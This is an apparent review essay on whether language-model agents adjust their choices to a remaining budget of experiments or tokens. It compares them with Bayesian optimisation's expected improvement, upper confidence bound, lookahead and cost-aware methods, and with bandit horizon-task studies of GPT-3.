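# Budget awareness in language-model agents: explicit reasoning about remaining resources and the exploration-exploitation balance of Bayesian optimisation

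## The question and the terms it needs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions one at a time and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Budget awareness covers an agent's ability to track its remaining resources, estimate what it will need, and choose accordingly. For example, an agent might have 20 runs to tune a chemical reaction. For each run, it picks a catalyst, a solvent and a temperature, a robot runs the reaction, and the agent sees the yield. A sensible agent uses the first few runs to try very different conditions, including some that will probably do badly, because a poor yield in one solvent still helps it plan the remaining runs. When only one run is left, there are no later runs to plan, so the agent should choose that run for its own result.

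The question is whether language models make this change when they are told how many runs remain. The natural comparison is Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments that take a lot of time or money. Its usual formulas do not account for the number of runs left.

Laboratories have begun to give agents this kind of job. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected an agent to an instrument that measures how much product a reaction has made. Their plate held 28 small reactions, or wells, made up of six oxidants at four doses each and four controls. A researcher approved 20 measurements, then about 20 minutes later asked for every well and raised the limit to 30, so the live campaign doesn't test how the agent chooses when it can't measure every well. The team therefore replayed the stored data to the same agent, running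 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, under limits from 1 to 28. Under tight limits, the agent chose wells it expected to be informative and typically reached the best one at about the seventh measurement. With a limit of 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. The agent seems to have responded to its budget, though only one campaign had the limit of 28.

### Budgets, caps and prices

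The *evaluation budget* is the fixed number of trials that a decision maker may run, and the *remaining budget* is the number left at a given step. The *horizon* is the number of choices still to come, counting the present one. Horizon and remaining budget are equal when each choice uses one trial, but many experimenters run trials in batches. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had models pick five experiments at a time on four of their seven datasets, so a budget of 50 experiments meant a horizon of 10.

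*Exploration* means choosing an option mainly to learn about it, while *exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best given what is already known. Many choices combine the two.

A language model acts through a *harness*, the software that runs its tools, keeps its history and enforces limits. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness with three parts to repair short computer programs. A loop sends the faulty program and the test results to the model, an evaluator runs each proposed fix, and a budget controller records the use of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and blocks any call that would exceed the limit. Some harnesses also insert a *budget counter*, a line of text at each step showing how much has been used and how much is left. In the Toronto laboratory, the agent reads its remaining budget from the campaign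 record every turn, and separate software blocks any measurement beyond the limit. An agent may therefore stay within its budget only because the harness prevents overspending.

Limits on tokens are *internal budgets*, because the model's own computation uses them up. Limits on experiments, tool calls, money, time or stock are *external budgets*, because the agent's actions use them up. Both terms come from *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can forecast either kind. Unlike a budget of experiments, an internal budget shrinks when the agent thinks about it.

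A hard cap also differs from a price per action, and the two call for different behaviour. Under a pure cap of 20 runs, an unused run is worth nothing, so an agent that still has something to learn may as well use all 20. If every run costs money, a run is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its price, and stopping after six can be the right decision even with 14 still available. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines a cap and prices in 304 question-answering tasks. A keyword search in local files costs 18 units, a web search 70, a "deep research" tool 260, and a call to a human 520, and each task has a spending limit. The benchmark's formula for the value of a run rewards a correct answer, subtracts something for every unit spent, and counts any overspending as the worst possible outcome.

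### Bayesian optimisation in one pass

Bayesian optimisation (BO) searches for the best input of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. For a chemical reaction, the function maps conditions to yield, and nobody can write down its formula. There are usually far more possible inputs than anyone could test. *Bayesian optimization for enzyme-catalyzed, site-selective acetylation of carbohydrate OH groups* describes a search over 10,163 combinations of five reaction parameters. For each starting material, the search began with eight randomly chosen sets of conditions.

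From this start, the method repeats a loop. It first fits a *surrogate model*, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The surrogate is a statistical approximation of the reaction that takes little compute. For every untried set of conditions, it gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty, which is usually small near conditions the chemists have already run and large far from them. An *acquisition function* then combines the predicted yield and the uncertainty into a single score. A set of conditions can score well because its predicted yield is high or because the prediction is so uncertain that the yield might turn out to be high, and the function determines how much each counts. The chemists run the conditions with the highest score next, add the result to the data, and fit the surrogate again.

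The surrogate model estimates the uncertainty, and its estimate may not match the chemistry. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that if the surrogate fits the material badly, the method can waste trials on regions that look uncertain only because of the bad fit.

The budget enters this loop only as a stopping condition. *Bayesian Optimization for General Reaction Conditions* (2025) describes the procedure as repeating until the result is satisfactory or the budget runs out. The usual acquisition functions do not depend on how much of the budget remains. Lookahead methods are the exception, because they score a trial partly by the later trials it makes possible.

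A language model can take over the job of choosing experiments. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) gave models the possible conditions and all past results, and asked for the next experiment, in campaigns of 20 rounds. The paper lists what the standing instructions contain, including the number of suggestions per round and advice to minimise the number of experiments, but the list does not include the budget of 20. A model's score in such a campaign is therefore weak evidence about budget awareness, since the model may never have been told its budget.

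The model can also share the work with BO. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, point out that the standard loop combines two steps: the acquisition function *proposes* a trial by ranking the candidates, and a selection rule *commits* to one. Their agent can review the proposal and overrule it. In such a system, the surrogate can still handle the statistics while the agent can, in principle, manage the budget.

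### Three abilities

Budget awareness involves three abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others. The first is tracking, which means knowing how much of the budget is left. The second is forecasting, which means estimating how much more the task will need. The third is adjusting its choices to both.

An agent might correctly note that it has 3 of 20 runs left but keep testing solvents in alphabetical order, tracking the budget without using it to decide what to test. Another agent might correctly estimate that it needs about eight more runs to settle on a catalyst without knowing that only three remain. Lin and colleagues isolate forecasting in much the same way, by replaying part of a finished run to the model and asking how much of the resource the rest will use, so that the forecast cannot affect the run. If a message from the harness identifies the next run as the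 last, an agent can make an excellent final choice without having tracked the budget or forecast its needs.

Low resource use is not a sign of any of the three. Wu and colleagues write that "budget compliance is not budget conditioning". They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 115 questions that it could answer properly only with the deep-research tool, under budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. The route through that tool uses about 322 units, so only the two larger budgets allowed it. GPT-5.4 used the tool on no questions under the smallest budget, one under the middle budget and three under the largest. In most episodes it called no tools. It used few units because it gave up or answered early, and tripling the budget hardly changed that.

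### Two measures of success

How an agent should use its last trial depends on the measure of success, and two measures are common. One is the *total reward over all trials*, in which every run counts, as when each batch of product goes to a customer. The other is the *best result found by the end*, in which only the best set of conditions matters and failed runs use up budget but don't otherwise lower the score.

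Suppose an agent has one run left. The best conditions it has found reliably yield 80 per cent, and an untried alternative will yield either 50 or 90 per cent with equal probability. If total reward counts, the agent should repeat the known conditions, because the alternative yields only 70 per cent on average. If only the best result counts, repeating them gains nothing, so the agent should try the alternative, which has an even chance of raising its best result to 90 per cent and cannot lower it. "Explore early, exploit late" is therefore too crude a standard. Under the second measure, exploring on the last run can be the right choice, and an experimenter should not score it as a failure to exploit.

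The same point changes how to interpret the Toronto replays. An agent that can measure all 28 wells will find the best one whatever order it measures them in, so working steadily through the plate is a good plan if only the final answer matters. Reaching the best well at the 21st measurement rather than the seventh is worse only if time matters or somebody might stop the campaign early.

The choice of measure can even reverse how good a method looks. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, the 2023 paper that presented the chemistry agent Coscientist, GPT-4 had at most 20 attempts to raise a reaction's yield. The paper reports the yield of each attempt and the best yield so far, both relative to the average over all conditions. Attempt by attempt, Bayesian optimisation stayed around zero, about what random picks would achieve. The paper cautions that this may only reflect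 a different balance of exploration and exploitation, and recommends judging performance by the best-so-far curve, on which GPT-4 was also ahead. *CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also scores speed. It allows 15 experiments, five of them fixed at the start, and reports how far the final best result falls short of the best possible. It separately reports the average of the best-so-far result over the ten chosen experiments, which favours methods that find good results early.

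### What would count as reasoning about the budget

Exploring early and exploiting later is weak evidence that an agent is using its remaining budget. Knowledge grows as the budget shrinks, so an agent that ignored the budget would also settle down once it had found something good, as Bayesian optimisation with an ordinary acquisition function often does. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to change only the stated remaining budget and keep the history, options, goal and other instructions the same. The cleanest way is to freeze a campaign at one point and ask for the next choice twice, once with "20 runs left" and once with "1 run left". If the choices shift in the direction that suits the measure of success, the agent is using the stated budget.

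The direction of an agent's response matters because an agent can respond to its budget in the wrong way. On 72 other questions, all of which cheap searches were enough to answer, Wu and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the expensive research tool in 1.4 per cent of cases under the two smaller budgets and in 19.4 per cent under the largest. The model responded to the larger budget by spending more on a tool it didn't need. The budgets also have to lie on either side of a point where the right choice changes, as 202 and 370 do around a cost of 322. Otherwise the agent has no reason to behave differently, as when it has 20 runs left rather than 19.

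A weaker design compares an agent that knows its budget with one that doesn't, and here the wording of the prompt can mislead. Nabi and colleagues held the real token cap fixed. With no mention of it, their model repaired 53.5 per cent of the programs, and with the cap announced, 57.9 per cent. That would pass for a benefit of budget information, except that a sentence of similar length about the program being one item in a batch of evaluations brought the figure to 60.7 per cent. Any test that adds a budget sentence needs a neutral sentence as its control. (They measured repairs completed, which is a step removed from the choices themselves, and they used small open models on short tasks.)

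Mentioning the budget in the model's written reasoning is not enough either. Akke and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of five leading models as they chose experiments in chemistry and biology. Exploration came up in 92 per cent of the texts. But the strength of the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare the chosen experiments were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The chosen experiments clustered around those already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues think the models do intend to explore but are bad at finding the regions where there is most to learn. Explicitly instructing the models to explore changed none of the study's measures.

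They studied statements about exploring, not budgets, but the same doubt applies to a line such as "with only two runs left, I should play it safe". The model has evidently read the number of runs left. To find out whether that number affected its choice, one has to change the number and ask again.

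## What the remaining budget should change, and how Bayesian optimisation treats it

A reader can tell whether Bayesian optimisation uses the remaining budget by checking whether the acquisition function includes the number of remaining trials. The two best-known acquisition functions, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound, leave it out. Researchers can write one that includes it, but for realistic problems they can only approximate its value.

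### Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound

For an untried input $x$, both formulas use the surrogate model's predicted result $\mu(x)$ and its uncertainty in that prediction, the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Higher results are better here, as with a yield.

*Expected improvement* (EI) is the average amount by which a trial at $x$ would beat the best result so far, written $y^*$. A trial that falls short counts as zero, because the chemist can still go back to the old conditions:

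$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-y^*,\,0)\big]=(\mu(x)-y^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-y^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true result, which is still unknown, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the surrogate's predicted distribution for it. $z$ is how many standard deviations the prediction lies above the best result so far, $y^*$. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, which equals the chance that the trial beats $y^*$. $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$.

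The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) adds the two outputs directly:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(x)=\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma(x)$$

The index $t$ is the number of the current trial, counted from the start, and $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is the weight on uncertainty. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analysed this rule as a compromise between always picking the input with the highest prediction, which tends to get stuck on a minor peak, and always picking the most uncertain input, which wastes trials on regions that can't contain the maximum.

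For a finite list of candidates, they proved a guarantee for the weight $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, with $\beta_t = 2\ln\!\big(|D|\,t^2\pi^2/(6\delta)\big)$, where $|D|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee covers campaigns of every length at once, so the proof has to divide $\delta$ among an unlimited number of trials. This division introduces the $t^2$ term, which makes the weight increase slowly. With the 10,163 candidates of the enzyme search and $\delta = 0.1$, the weight is 4.9 on the first trial and 6.0 on the twentieth, whether the chemist stops there or runs another 200.

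So the theoretical weight depends on the trials already made, and it rises as the budget runs out. The chosen trials may still become less exploratory, but only because $\sigma(x)$ shrinks as data come in. *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) uses a different weight, based on the most that the previous $t-1$ trials could have revealed about the function. That weight also depends only on past trials. Many users fix the weight. Lam, Willcox and Wolpert (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with a Finite Budget*, set it to 3 in their experiments and describe both EI and UCB as "oblivious" to the number of evaluations left.

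### Two meanings of "implicit"

The literature is inconsistent about whether Bayesian optimisation handles the trade-off between exploration and exploitation explicitly. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026) call the trade-off explicit in Bayesian optimisation, because an acquisition function encodes it, and implicit in language models, because it lies somewhere in the model's reasoning over a prompt. Srinivas and colleagues, however, write that the UCB rule "implicitly negotiates" it.

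The upper confidence bound (UCB) formula explicitly sets how much predicted yield one unit of uncertainty is worth, but it doesn't justify that rate. Uncertainty is worth something mostly because the chemist can use what they learn in later trials, and the formula doesn't include the number of trials left.

With a language model, the budget can be explicit while the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is not. The prompt may state that 3 of 20 runs are left, but nobody can write down how the model weighs a promising reaction against an unfamiliar one. A prompt can also omit the budget. Almasi and colleagues allowed 30 evaluations per run, but the sample prompts in their paper give the model only past results and parameter ranges, not the number of evaluations left. In one of their designs, a model writes out numerical weights for exploitation and three kinds of exploration, which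 makes the trade-off explicit but still leaves out the budget. Budget awareness concerns only whether the budget is explicit, which is a separate question from whether the trade-off is.

### Four doors and a probe

A small invented example shows what an experimenter can lose by ignoring the budget. The experimenter can choose a safe option S, any of four doors, or a probe P, and each choice uses one trial. All numbers are gains over the best result so far, and only the best result found by the end counts. S gives a sure gain of 0.3. One door, unknown to the experimenter, gives 1, and the other three give nothing. P gives nothing but reveals the winning door.

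With one trial left, S is best, because a door is worth 0.25 on average and the probe is worthless with no trial left to use its result. With two trials left, the experimenter should probe first and then open the right door, which guarantees a gain of 1.

| First choice | Expected gain, one trial left | Expected gain, two trials left |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option S | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| A door | 0.25 | 0.50 |
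| Probe P | 0 | 1.00 |

The order in the last column is exactly the reverse of the order in the middle one. (The last column assumes the best possible second choice in each row.)

EI uses the middle column no matter how many trials are left, so it picks S. On the second trial, a door has a one-in-four chance of improving on S by 0.7, which adds 0.175 and brings the expected total to 0.475. That is less than half of what the probe makes possible, and slightly less than the expected result of opening two doors in a row.

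Raising the weight on uncertainty doesn't help. With a weight of 1, UCB gives S a score of 0.30 and a door about 0.68, so it wrongly opens a door both with two trials left and with one left. No weight would make it choose the probe, because UCB rewards uncertainty about an option's own result, and the probe's result is certain to be zero.

In this example the loss shrinks as the budget grows. EI takes S first and then opens doors one by one, so its expected gain is 0.65 with three trials and 0.825 with four, and with five it is sure to find the winning door. EI loses most when the budget is just large enough to use information but too small to try everything.

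The example exaggerates in that a Gaussian process without measurement noise has no pure probes. In such a model, a trial whose result is already certain reveals nothing about other inputs. Informative trials therefore have uncertain results, so EI and UCB gain information as a by-product.

EI is a *myopic rule*. Unlike a lookahead rule, it values every trial only by its immediate result, as if that trial were the last.

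### The last trial

Choosing the input with the highest expected improvement (EI) is correct on the last trial if measurements are free of noise and the best observed value is what counts. After that trial, the experimenter keeps the better of the old best $y^*$ and the new result $f(x)$, which equals $y^* + \max(f(x)-y^*,0)$. Since $y^*$ is already fixed, the input with the highest average outcome is the one with the highest average value of the second term, and that average is EI.

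*Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) bases its planning method on this identity. *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) states the same result for trials of unequal cost, provided the remaining budget covers the chosen trial.

The best choice for the last trial can still be a highly uncertain candidate. Suppose the best result so far is 10. Candidate A has a predicted result of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and candidate B has a predicted result of 9 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement (EI) is 0.315 for A and 0.396 for B, so the last trial should go to B, even though its predicted result is below the current best. B has only a 31 per cent chance of beating 10, compared with about 66 per cent for A, but when it does, the average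 improvement is 1.28, compared with 0.48 for A. The experimenter keeps the result of 10 if the trial fails, which favours the candidate with the wider spread.

"Always exploit at the end" is therefore not a theorem. It does hold when total reward counts, and A is then the better choice. The EI result has conditions of its own:

- With noisy measurements, a high reading may be luck, so an improvement in the best reading is no longer the same as an improvement in the reaction.
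- If the chemist may finally adopt conditions that nobody has tested, the last trial should maximise the best *prediction* after the new data. A formula called the knowledge gradient does this.
- The surrogate's uncertainty has to be about right. If B's standard deviation were 1.7 instead of 2, its EI would fall to 0.292 and A would win.

### Planning over all remaining trials

The table for the doors already contains the general method. To value a first choice, take its immediate gain, then go through its possible results, work out the best next choice after each, and average. With more trials the same step repeats. This is *dynamic programming*, which solves a chain of decisions by working backwards from the last. Lam and colleagues set out Bayesian optimisation with a fixed budget in this way, and Jiang and colleagues give the compact version:

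$$v_t(x\mid D)=\mathrm{EI}(x\mid D)+\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{x'}\,v_{t-1}\big(x'\mid D\cup\{(x,y)\}\big)\Big],\qquad v_1=\mathrm{EI}$$

Here $t$ is the number of trials left, including the present one, $D$ is the set of results so far, and $v_t(x\mid D)$ is the value of trying $x$ now. The first term is the immediate improvement. To compute the second, we take each possible result $y$ under the surrogate, add the pair $(x,y)$ to the data, and find the value of the best next input $x'$ with $t-1$ trials left. $\mathbb{E}_y$ averages these values over the possible results. This kind of equation is a *Bellman recursion*.

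The improvements add up to the total improvement because each is measured from the best result so far. For the probe, the immediate term is zero and the second term is 1. The subscript $t$ is the remaining budget, and when $t=1$ only EI is left.

The recursion has no separate weight for exploration. Exploration is valuable because it improves later trials, so it is worth a lot when many remain and nothing when none do. Kharkovskii, Ling and Low (2020), in *Nonmyopic Gaussian Process Optimization with Macro-Actions*, make the same observation for a search scored by the sum of all its results. Their planner balances exploration and exploitation without a bonus for information if it looks ahead over the entire budget. If the budget extends beyond what the planner can cover, they add a bonus to encourage more exploration, which in effect substitutes for the trials that the plan leaves out. The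 weight in UCB can also be seen as a substitute for a plan, though Srinivas and colleagues derived it differently.

The recursion is hard to compute because it nests a maximum inside an average inside another maximum, adding one maximum and one average for each trial. Suppose a chemist with 10,163 candidates simplified every trial to five possible results. Planning two trials would involve about 500 million combinations of a first choice, a result and a second choice. Planning three would involve about 26 trillion combinations, and planning 20 would involve more than $10^{93}$.

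Planning ahead is harder when inputs and results are continuous. Lam and colleagues point out that there are then uncountably many possible data sets, and that each trial adds one dimension to them for every input variable and one for the result. *Hyper-parameter Tuning under a Budget Constraint* (2019) describes the same obstacle in tuning machine-learning models, where the number of reachable situations grows exponentially with the remaining horizon.

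### Simulating the rest of the campaign

Lam and colleagues avoid the nested maxima with *rollout*. For each candidate, the program simulates a few possible results and continues the campaign from each one. It makes the simulated later choices with a fixed rule that takes little compute, rather than searching for the best ones. The rule chooses the point with the highest EI in every simulated trial except the last, where it chooses the point with the highest prediction. For the real last trial, they use EI. The candidate's score is its immediate improvement plus the average improvement in the simulated continuations. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of simulated trials, so they simulated two to five.

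They tested the method on 24 random functions, with ten starting points each and a budget of 15 evaluations. They measured the gap, which is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, from 0 to 1. EI averaged 0.762 and UCB 0.711. The 16 versions of rollout, which differed in how far they looked ahead and how much they discounted later gains, averaged from 0.767 to 0.842. The best version looked four evaluations ahead without discounting. Its median gap was 0.917, compared with 0.777 for EI.

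Those conditions were favourable, because the surrogate had exactly the statistical properties the team had used to generate the functions, and 0.842 is the best of 16 versions, picked after the fact. Results on four standard test functions were mixed. The team compared four versions of rollout with five other methods on the mean and median gap for each function, and rollout came first on three of these eight measures. Predictive entropy search, which chooses trials for what they reveal about the location of the optimum, also came first on three. On the six-hump camel function, plain EI beat all four rollout versions on both measures.

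Looking further ahead didn't reliably help either. Without discounting, the average gap was 0.818 when looking two trials ahead, 0.793 for three, 0.842 for four and 0.812 for five.

Rollout values a candidate trial by assuming that a mediocre rule will choose the trials after it. Jiang and colleagues' program instead searches for good later trials too, by building a tree of scenarios. In the four-step version, the first trial branches into ten possible results, each second trial into five, and each third trial into three, which makes 211 trials to choose. Solving the nested problems one inside the other would take far too long, so the program adjusts all 211 trials together until the value of the whole tree stops rising. The chemist then runs only the first trial, and the program builds a new tree after the real result comes in.

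They ran this on nine test functions that earlier researchers had selected as hard, on the argument that lookahead helps most on hard functions. They repeated the test 100 times on each function.

| Rule | Average gap | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|
| EI | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Two-step tree | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three-step tree | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four-step tree | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| 12-step plan, later trials planned as one batch | 0.763 | 15.6 |

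Most of the gain comes from the first extra step. The fourth step multiplies the computing time by five and adds 0.006. Results also vary widely across the nine functions. On the two Shekel functions, EI reached about 0.35 and the four-step tree about 0.8. Without those two, the four-step tree's average advantage over EI falls from 0.18 to 0.10. On the eggholder function, EI reached 0.627 and the best of the three trees 0.577.

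The method in the last row of the table reduces computation by simplifying the lookahead. It plans 12 trials ahead, but for each possible result of the first trial it chooses the other 11 as a single batch, without adjusting to results along the way. On average, it did worse than the more myopic methods early in the campaign and better later. An agent that plans well for a long budget may show the same pattern, so an experimenter who scores only the first few trials could wrongly conclude that it plans poorly.

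### Errors in the surrogate

Jiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the gains level off after three steps: larger trees are harder to optimise, and a longer plan depends more on the surrogate being right. Yue and Al Kontar (2019), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, study the dependence on the surrogate. They prove that rollout does at least as well on average as the fixed rule it uses to choose simulated trials, provided that the rule meets a consistency condition, for example that it would make the same later choices if restarted halfway. But that average is calculated under the surrogate, and if the surrogate is wrong, each simulated trial builds on the errors of the one before.

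This can reverse the result in the doors example. Suppose the planner is built on the assumption that the probe reveals the winning door, but the probe actually points to a door at random. With two trials, the planner probes, opens the indicated door and gains 0.25 on average. EI, which does not account for the second trial, still gets 0.475.

Yue and Al Kontar therefore propose choosing the planning distance separately at each trial. Their rule compares the estimated benefit of looking further ahead with a bound on the accumulated error, and uses the myopic choice if no distance passes this test. They think even a short lookahead is worthwhile, and note that most studies use a fixed distance of two to five trials.

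When a program plans two to five trials ahead, the remaining budget affects its choice only in the last few trials. Lam and colleagues' program simulates up to its planning distance or the end of the budget, whichever comes first. With a distance of four and the same data, it makes the same choice with 12 trials left as with 8. Kharkovskii and colleagues criticise the earlier methods in general for behaving myopically, because they are practical for at most about five observations, usually far fewer than the budget. Their own method plans further ahead by choosing among fixed sequences of measurements, such as a stretch of an underwater vehicle's route. In one simulated search for plankton with a budget of 20, it planned eight observations ahead.

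### When trials differ in cost

The planning problem changes when the budget is in hours or money and some trials use more of it than others. A common adjustment is to divide EI by the cost of the trial. Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* that both plain EI and EI per unit of cost can be worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

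The proof uses a simple example with a budget of 1.1. One large trial uses the whole budget, and its result has a standard deviation of 1. Another 110 small trials use 0.01 each, and their results have a standard deviation of 0.01. Every trial's predicted result equals the best result so far. EI per unit of cost is slightly higher for the small trials, so the rule runs one of them first, which leaves too little budget for the large trial. Running all 110 small trials gives an expected improvement of about 0.025, compared with 0.40 for the large trial.

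Plain EI fails in the opposite case. If the cheap trials have a standard deviation of 0.99, it still selects the expensive one, whose expected improvement is slightly higher at 0.40, although 110 cheap trials would yield an expected improvement of about 2.5.

Astudillo and colleagues' own method extends the scenario trees to costs that the experimenter has to learn along the way. Even its one-step formula includes the remaining budget, because it multiplies EI by the probability that the trial will fit within that budget. The full method plans up to four trials ahead. Since four trials rarely exhaust a real budget, it gives each plan a smaller provisional budget, estimated by simulating a few cheaper choices and capped at the amount actually left.

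The paper compares its method with three simpler rules on eight problems, including tuning neural networks and controlling a robot that pushes an object to a target. The four-step version generally matched or beat the simpler rules. The paper reports the gains as curves and gives no overall figure.

One of those simpler rules divides EI by the trial's cost raised to the power $\nu$, where $\nu$ is the share of the initial budget still left. Early on, $\nu$ is near 1 and expensive trials are penalised almost fully. Towards the end, $\nu$ approaches 0 and cost hardly matters. The rule takes almost no extra computation, but the remaining budget changes only the weight it gives to cost. If all trials cost the same, the rule divides every score by the same number and so makes the same choices as EI, however many trials are left.

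Astudillo and colleagues also halved the budget on three of the problems. The lookahead method seemed to benefit from being given its budget in advance, while the rule with the exponent did not.

Lee and colleagues apply rollout to the same kind of problem and also estimate costs with a surrogate, but they assume that the cost of a trial is deterministic. Their simulated campaigns use EI per unit of cost for every trial except the last, which uses plain EI, so they tend to begin with low-cost trials and end with a high-cost one. In a toy problem built to show how a myopic rule can fail, the rule uses so much of the budget early on that it can no longer evaluate the region with the best value, while the planner goes there in time. Their method generally did better than EI and EI per unit of cost on three tuning problems and one sensor-placement problem.

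### The price of including the budget

Bayesian optimisation can take explicit account of the budget, but this requires more computation. In Astudillo and colleagues' experiments, the four-step method took between 87 and 443 seconds to choose a trial, while EI took between 2 and 12. Whether the extra time matters depends on how long each trial takes. One of their tuning problems stands in for training runs of two to ten hours, so a few minutes of planning would hardly matter there. For a function that takes a second to evaluate, the same time would be enough for hundreds of extra trials.

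Because lookahead methods take more computation, plain expected improvement (EI) is the convenient baseline for comparisons with language models. However, its formula doesn't include the number of remaining trials. If the prompt tells a model that three runs are left, a win over EI could come from that information or from chemical knowledge that the surrogate lacks. A lookahead method with the same budget would be a stricter baseline, at least in the last few trials, when it can plan to the end of the campaign.

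## Bandit experiments: do models explore more when more choices remain?

A *multi-armed bandit* is a simple game for studying exploration and exploitation. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly among several machines, called arms, without knowing their average payouts, and after each choice sees only what the chosen arm paid. In the usual version, the player tries to maximise total reward over a fixed number of choices.

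In some bandits, the right choice depends only on how many choices are left. Suppose a known arm always pays 0.6. A new arm pays 1 every time with probability 0.4, and otherwise pays 0 every time. With $N$ choices left, the known arm yields $0.6N$. A player who tries the new arm first learns immediately which kind it is. If it is good, the player stays with it and collects $N$. If it is bad, the player gets 0 once and then 0.6 on each of the other $N-1$ choices. On average, trying it first yields

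$$0.4N+0.6\times0.6\,(N-1)=0.76N-0.36$$

This exceeds $0.6N$ when $N$ is greater than 2.25, so trying the new arm pays only with three or more choices left.

| Choices left | Stay with the known arm | Try the new arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 14.84 |

The player should try the new arm immediately or not at all, because waiting leaves fewer choices in which to use a good result. The threshold of three choices applies only because the goal is to maximise total reward.

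### The horizon task

An ordinary bandit game is a poor test of whether players consider how many choices remain (the horizon), because they learn more about the arms as the horizon shrinks. Players also tend to repeat choices that gave high rewards, so the arm they know least about is usually the one that has seemed worse. In 2014, the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the *horizon task*, which avoids both problems.

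The player sees two slot machines whose payouts vary around fixed averages. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. At the first free choice, the player has the same kind of information in both versions, so any systematic difference in that choice must come from the number of choices left. This no longer holds at the second free choice, because the payouts players have seen by then depend on what they chose.

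The dictated choices also let the experimenter distinguish two kinds of exploration. *Directed exploration* means choosing an option because the player knows less about it. To test for it, the experimenter has the player use one machine three times and the other once. Suppose machine A has paid 40, 44 and 42, and machine B has paid 38. A is the obvious pick with one choice left, but with six left B may be worth trying, because a single payout is weak evidence about its average. *Random exploration* means choosing more erratically, with less regard for which machine looks better. To test for it, the experimenter has the player use each machine twice, so that neither offers more information than the other.

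*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined horizon-task data from 1,392 participants. With six choices left, participants favoured the less familiar machine more than they did with one choice left, and their choices were noisier. A standard statistical model predicted 80.7 per cent of choices in the one-choice games but only 73.2 per cent in the six-choice games. Neural networks that were also given the participant's identity were still six percentage points less accurate in the six-choice games. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the extra variation is truly random, although a better model might find a pattern in it. Within the six-choice games, participants became more predictable as fewer choices remained.

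### GPT-3 and its successors, 2022 to 2024

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave a text version of the task to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. They listed the four past payouts in the prompt and asked the model to maximise its winnings over either "one additional round" or "six additional rounds". This is close to an ideal test of whether a model acts on a stated horizon, because the experimenters controlled the history and varied the number of rounds.

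GPT-3 did not detectably explore more when more choices remained. Binz and Schulz estimated how much the longer horizon changed the log-odds of choosing the less familiar machine when both looked equally good. The estimate was −0.15 (standard error 0.27), whereas people show a positive effect. The estimate's 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.38, so GPT-3 could have had a modest tendency towards directed exploration that the experiment didn't detect. The longer horizon didn't make GPT-3's choices detectably noisier either (−0.02, standard error 0.02). GPT-3's most visible tendency was a strong preference for the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suspect that this came partly from training on next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again.

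GPT-3 still did better than people. Its average *regret*, the amount lost by not choosing the better machine, was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. In the six-choice games, people started with higher regret but matched GPT-3 by the end. With only six choices, a player who always takes the better-looking machine loses little, so a good score in this task doesn't show that the player considers how many choices remain.

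The set-up may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The model had to name a machine as its next word, with no room to reason about the horizon first. The researchers also set its *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so GPT-3 gave the same answer whenever it saw the same prompt. Any "random" exploration could therefore have appeared only as inconsistency between different games.

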